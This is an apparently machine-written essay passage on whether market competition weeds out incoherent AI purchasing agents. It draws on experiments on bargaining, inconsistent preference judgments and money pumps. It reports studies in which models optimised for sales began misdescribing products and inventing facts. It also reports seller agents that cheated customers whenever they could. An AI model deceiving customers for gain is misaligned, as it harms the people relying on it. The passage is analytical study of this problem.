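The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If the model had no effect on rankings, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The employees also rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

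This evidence is about bargaining skill, not coherence, and it comes from a small group of volunteers at one company. But a preference cycle should be even harder for a customer to notice than a low price. Anthropic could see the difference because it had both models trade the same goods, which an ordinary customer can't do. Developers' tests are therefore likely to select against bad agents more strongly than customers' choices do.

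When an AI agent wastes money, the user often bears the loss, while the developer decides whether to keep the model. If a subscription costs $20 a month and the agent wastes another $5 of the user's money, the developer still receives $20. Investors can also support a developer whose products lose money, which is the exception that Friedman made for firms with outside resources. A bad purchasing agent can go on spending as long as its owner keeps paying, whereas a human trader who makes bad bets eventually runs out of money to bet.

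### What competition rewards

Customers choose agents for many reasons, including speed, price and a pleasant manner, so the most coherent agent may not sell best. They also buy a whole product, not just a model. Software around the model may limit its spending, record its orders and require three quotes for every purchase, so a product with a less coherent model but better software could outsell its rivals.

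Selection can also reward agents that harm customers, and such agents can be perfectly coherent, for example if they lie whenever lying raises sales. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models on feedback from simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models won more sales, votes and engagement, but also began to misdescribe products and make up facts.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated markets for expert services, such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Customers' agents gave most of their business to one seller, and prices were usually lower than in comparable markets with people. But sellers instructed to pursue their own interest, or given no objective, often cheated almost every time they could, probably because customers could compare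 prices but could not tell whether they had needed the service.

### Copying, retraining and speed

Competition could work much faster on AI agents than on human investors. Telling a slightly better trader from a slightly worse one would take 1,600 years, but a developer comparing two AI agents could run 1,600 one-year trials at once, or simulate them in far less time. Giving both agents the same tasks would remove shared luck from the comparison, so even fewer trials might be enough.

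The trials have to be independent, though. If 1,600 copies buy the same share on the same day, they provide about as much evidence as one copy.

A developer can also correct every copy of a model at once, whereas the Indian textile firms let good practices lapse and seldom adopted one another's. This is the best reason to expect selection to weed out irrationality more effectively among AI agents than economists have found it does among companies.

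Exact copying also has a drawback, because selection requires agents to differ. If every shopping agent takes the first offer, doing so puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, every model had this bias to some degree, so a customer who switched models might not have escaped it.

Models may also change too quickly for selection to finish. Winter's argument about firms requires successful behavior to persist, but a new version of a model can change more than the old one's mistakes. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. Anyone who had learned to correct for the old bias would have had to work out a new correction.

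### Choices that the market has not tested

An AI agent, like the baker with his father's £3 price, can do well in familiar conditions and still choose badly in new ones. Current models can give inconsistent answers when only the form of the question changes. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms for a customer with stated tastes.

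The researchers asked models for the most a customer would pay for each of two hotel rooms. If a model answers $200 for the first and $230 for the second, and the rooms cost $150 and $170, the second room is the better deal by $10. The researchers also showed models both offers together and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent. If the model answers that it would have to fall by $10, that answer implies that the first room is the better deal.

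The two methods clearly favored different offers in 2.1 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. For every model, Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that its average answers all fit one set of dollar values. They assume that a dollar is worth the same to the customer whichever offer she takes. This is reasonable for most small purchases but less so for rent. A company whose software always asked the model the same way would never see this inconsistency, however many purchases it made.

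An agent's inconsistent choices may also come from a mixture of rankings that are each consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two jokes was funnier, and similar questions. One model tended to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. In nearly all the cases tested, random noise around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better.

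Such a model would sometimes refuse a dealer who tried to run a money pump on it, but the dealer could ask again. If the losses led the developer to retrain the model, it might learn to use one ranking when it trades and the whole mixture of rankings for everything else. People who lost money on long shots seem to have learned a similarly narrow lesson when they lowered their prices for those bets.

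How far a correction carries over to other markets probably depends on what the developer changes. Limiting how often an agent switches between storage services won't make its choice of flights more consistent. Training the agent to give every option a value in money, and to check new choices against old ones, could make it more consistent in many markets at once. But it would still be trained mostly on choices with a price, and people who expect coherent AI are often more concerned with choices that have none, such as whether an agent would let its owners shut it down.
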